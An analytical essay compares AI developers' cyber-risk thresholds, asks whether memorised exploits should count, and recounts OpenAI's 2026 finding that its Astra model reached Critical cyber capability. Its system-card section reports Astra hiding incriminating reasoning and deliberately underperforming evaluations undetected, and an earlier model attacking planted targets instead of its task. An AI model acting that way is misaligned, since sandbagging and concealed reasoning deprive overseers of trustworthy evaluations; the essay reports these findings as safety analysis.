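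Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under a separate framework that it wrote to comply with California's frontier AI law. Anthropic's announcement of that framework describes capability tiers but does not give their wording.

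Anthropic's proposal for regulation lists large-scale discovery of vulnerabilities among four catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company therefore wants governments to regulate this risk, although its own voluntary policy sets no threshold for it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The framework defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. One of its examples of how a model could increase an attack's impact is finding vulnerabilities automatically, but the definition doesn't require the model to produce anything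 new. A model that helped thousands of unskilled people use old exploits could fall within it.

### Three results under each policy

Suppose one model reproduces a catalogued worm, a second turns an N-day into a working attack, and a third finds and exploits a zero-day. The thresholds apply to each result as follows.

| | Reproduces a catalogued worm | Turns an N-day into a working attack | Finds and exploits a zero-day |
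|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Only if this removes a bottleneck | Probably, if the model can do it repeatedly | Yes, if automated and useful in real operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | Only as part of a novel strategy | Counts towards it, but one is not "many" |
| OpenAI, legal tiers | Tier 1 | Tier 1 or 2 | Tier 2, or partial evidence for Tier 3 |
| Google | Only if it adds severe harm | Only if it adds severe harm | Only if it adds severe harm |
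| Anthropic, voluntary policy | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |

The worm is the easiest case if the model only repeats it. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, where someone could still download the worm from GitHub, so a copy alone adds almost no harm. OpenAI's Tier 1 examples include requests for publicly documented information about exploits, which closely match this case.

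The answer can change if the model also gets the worm running for someone who couldn't have done it alone. Google's cyber threshold doesn't specify who has to benefit, so help to a beginner would count if the expected harm were severe. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify whose bottleneck the model has to remove, and recalled code with good instructions might be enough for an attacker held back by a lack of programming skill.

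The amount of harm matters too, and OpenAI's two documents set very different amounts. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A worm that caused $10 billion in damage would exceed the legal figure in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall far short of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

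Whether writing N-day exploits meets the High threshold depends on how the threshold is read. One way to reach High is to automate the "discovery and exploitation" of useful vulnerabilities. A model that starts from a published patch exploits a flaw that someone else discovered, so on a strict reading it has done only half of what the threshold requires. But the threshold introduces its list of methods with "including", which suggests that a model could remove a bottleneck in other ways. Xiao and colleagues consider writing N-day exploits to be one such bottleneck.

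An N-day exploit does not meet the zero-day part of OpenAI's 2025 description of High, though it might meaningfully assist with an intrusion. The legal tiers are also ambiguous here, because an attack on an N-day may use known methods, which suggests Tier 1, and still remove a bottleneck, which suggests Tier 2.

Whether the model recalled the exploit matters indirectly, as evidence of what else it can do. A model that recalled one published exploit can attack machines with that flaw but may be unable to turn next month's patches into exploits, whereas one that worked the exploit out from the patch can probably do the same with others. The High threshold doesn't exclude recall, but it concerns operations at scale, so a single recalled exploit is weak evidence that the model meets it.

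A zero-day meets the novelty requirement in OpenAI's Critical threshold, but the threshold also requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, without giving a number. Mythos Preview's exploits for zero-days in every major operating system and web browser would appear to meet at least most of this threshold. However, Mythos Preview is Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's framework does not apply to it, and Anthropic's own policy had no cyber threshold.

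"Novel strategies" is harder to interpret, because an attack can combine familiar techniques in a new order, as Mythos Preview's attacks did. Many capable models might qualify if a new combination is enough, but most human attackers would not if the techniques themselves must be new.

### The comparison with biology

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes known from new threats more clearly in biology than in cybersecurity. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to create "known biological or chemical threats". A model that only recalled and explained published methods could reach this level if novices could not have used those methods without it.

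In biology, a model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full process of making a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention. The word "regulated" means that a model can also reach Critical by making a known agent entirely by itself. Cybersecurity has no equivalent, so a model that carried out a known attack from start to finish would reach High at most.

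Anthropic also separates known from new chemical and biological weapons. Its threshold for known weapons covers models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds. Its threshold for new weapons covers models that could replace the few leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Neither threshold requires an evaluator to find out whether the model memorised the information it gave.

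OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats biology and cybersecurity differently. One possible reason is that a patch can stop a known exploit on every machine that installs it, while no comparable protection against a known pathogen can reach the public overnight. That argument is weaker for machines whose owners patch slowly or can't patch at all. A known exploit stays dangerous to those machines, much as a known pathogen does to people, so OpenAI's wording for biology would fit them better than its wording for cybersecurity.

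OpenAI's criteria for deciding which kinds of risk to track are closer to the approach it takes in biology. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not have produced the outcome at the same scale or cost, or when used by the same kind of attacker. Even an old worm could therefore meet the criterion if the person using it could never have used it before. However, OpenAI applies the criterion to whole categories of risk, not to individual test results.

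### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical threshold to a model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI based this on several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, but didn't name the tests. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

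On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence, starting with a perfect score on ExploitBench, the benchmark of known V8 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had fully succeeded in about half the cases on that benchmark.

To address memorisation, OpenAI cited "contamination concerns" and built a second benchmark, labelled June–August 2026, from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra took control of the program much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. In the process, it found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain.

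The newer benchmark makes memory a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it. OpenAI's announcement gives no knowledge cut-off for Astra, and some of the model's training was still under way in July. Some of the June vulnerabilities could in principle have reached the training data, though exploits for them would have had little time to spread widely. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar weakness, because a newer model may have seen more recent material.

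The two zero-days are stronger evidence of synthesis, since OpenAI was still reporting them to the software's maintainers. They also make the benchmark score harder to interpret, because a successful attack that relied on a zero-day shows more ability than the test required but doesn't show that Astra could have succeeded with the assigned vulnerability alone.

Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control. These attacks match the wording of the Critical threshold much more closely than a benchmark score does.

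OpenAI's published findings do not completely match the threshold. The threshold requires exploits in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's summary refers instead to many well-protected systems and to work "without a person guiding each step", so a person could have guided some steps. The announcement describes attacks on a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system in expert-led assessments, but doesn't state how much the experts helped. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but the published examples are fewer than "many" would normally suggest.

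OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with nearly the same finding but adds the word "new", describing the model as able to develop "new ways" to exploit flaws. The evidence in the earlier announcement establishes new vulnerabilities and working exploit chains, but not that the techniques were new, which would be a much stronger claim.

The system card also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. Reasoning that shows no sign of recall is therefore weaker evidence that Astra worked something out for itself, and a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

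Another test suggests that Astra is less likely to inflate its scores by cheating. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted targets that a model could attack instead of solving the assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later revised the system card to add that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

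Memorisation probably made little difference to the September decision. If OpenAI had ignored the perfect ExploitBench score, the zero-days and the expert-led attacks would still have supported the Critical level. The evidence in August was less clear, and OpenAI acted before settling the question.

Astra also reached the Critical level before OpenAI had updated the policy that defines it. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to revise the policy before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress, but two weeks later OpenAI was still applying the old definition.

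### Whether recalled code should count

One position is that developers should discount recall, so that a threshold tracks what a model can do on its own. The best argument for it is that a threshold is useful only if it predicts how a model would perform on untested targets, and recalling a known exploit is weak evidence of that. If developers count recall, they may impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them and fail to notice when a later model gains the ability to write exploits on its own.

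OpenAI and Anthropic both act on this view when they choose tests. OpenAI built its newer V8 benchmark because of possible contamination, and Anthropic turned to zero-days partly because it could not easily tell new ability from remembered solutions. In the thresholds described here, neither company discounts results that come from recall.

Discounting recall is difficult because it requires estimating how much of it there was, and the available methods can give very different estimates, as they did for the effect of cheating on Cybench scores. A developer also has a commercial reason to attribute an alarming result to recall, and outsiders usually can't check because the training data is secret.

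Others hold that recall should count because the effects are what matter. Someone whose files a worm destroys is no better off if the worm came from the model's training data. Google's threshold reflects this view because it is based on how much expected harm a model adds, whether or not the attack is new. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known biological weapons reflect it too.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time of the 2025 revision, similarly objects that the High cyber threshold requires "automating", although AI could make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. The word "including" in the threshold may partly answer this objection, but the post is right that the wording is vague. The post also argues that misuse is relatively low-stakes when a developer keeps control of the model, because people would probably notice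 small attacks before large ones and the developer could then withdraw the model. This argument is weaker for a worm, which can spread widely before anyone responds, and it fails for a model people have already downloaded.

To measure a model's effects properly, an evaluator has to know what attackers could have done without it. This requires experiments with people, such as the one by Yu and colleagues. Such experiments are slow compared with the pace of model releases, and few would show what happens when a skilled criminal group uses the model or when the target is a hospital with unpatched systems.

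Google compares its models with a world that has no generative AI, and OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Measured against a fixed baseline, a model can provide a lot of extra help even if anyone could get the same help from a free one. Restricting the measured model would then burden legitimate users without doing much to stop attackers.

Both companies allow for this after a model has crossed a threshold. When Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and find that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These provisions make the policies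 more realistic, but they also mean that one careless developer can lead others to weaken their protections.

A third position is to act whenever a developer can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI holds this position most explicitly, reporting in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold in such cases "even in the absence of direct evidence". It did much the same with Astra in August 2026. Google has a milder version, an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches the level that matters. If a closer look shows the model is still far from that level, Google may simply adjust the alert.

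The argument for acting early is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, *C* the cost of safeguards it turns out not to need, and *H* the expected harm from leaving out safeguards it does need. Safeguards are then worth having when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If the harm would be 99 times the cost, safeguards are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. Suppose an evaluator was 50% sure that a model had the ability, then learned that it might have memorised the test and lowered the estimate to 10%. The evaluator should still recommend the safeguards, so doubts about recall can be reasonable and still not change the decision. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *C* or *H* for a real model.

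Memorisation also makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that high scores on them don't prove that it has. A model that fails a test whose answers it may have memorised probably lacks the ability, unless it failed on purpose. If it passes, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it used memory or skill.

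Acting early can take a lot of computing power and delay training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. It took these measures partly in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as well as out of caution about Astra. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could also slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

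Requiring precautions whenever developers can't rule out a capability may also stop distinguishing between models. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. This protects the public if some models do reach it, but outsiders can no longer tell from the precautions which ones have. As models improve and their written reasoning becomes less revealing, developers will probably find it harder to rule capabilities out.

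OpenAI restricted Astra first, then tested it on newer vulnerabilities to try to discount recall before assigning a level 25 days later. This order worked well because the model produced zero-days in the later tests. If it had produced only exploits for old vulnerabilities, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions on a model that might have been relying on memory. OpenAI's framework sets no standard of proof for that decision and leaves the recommendation to an internal group of company leaders.
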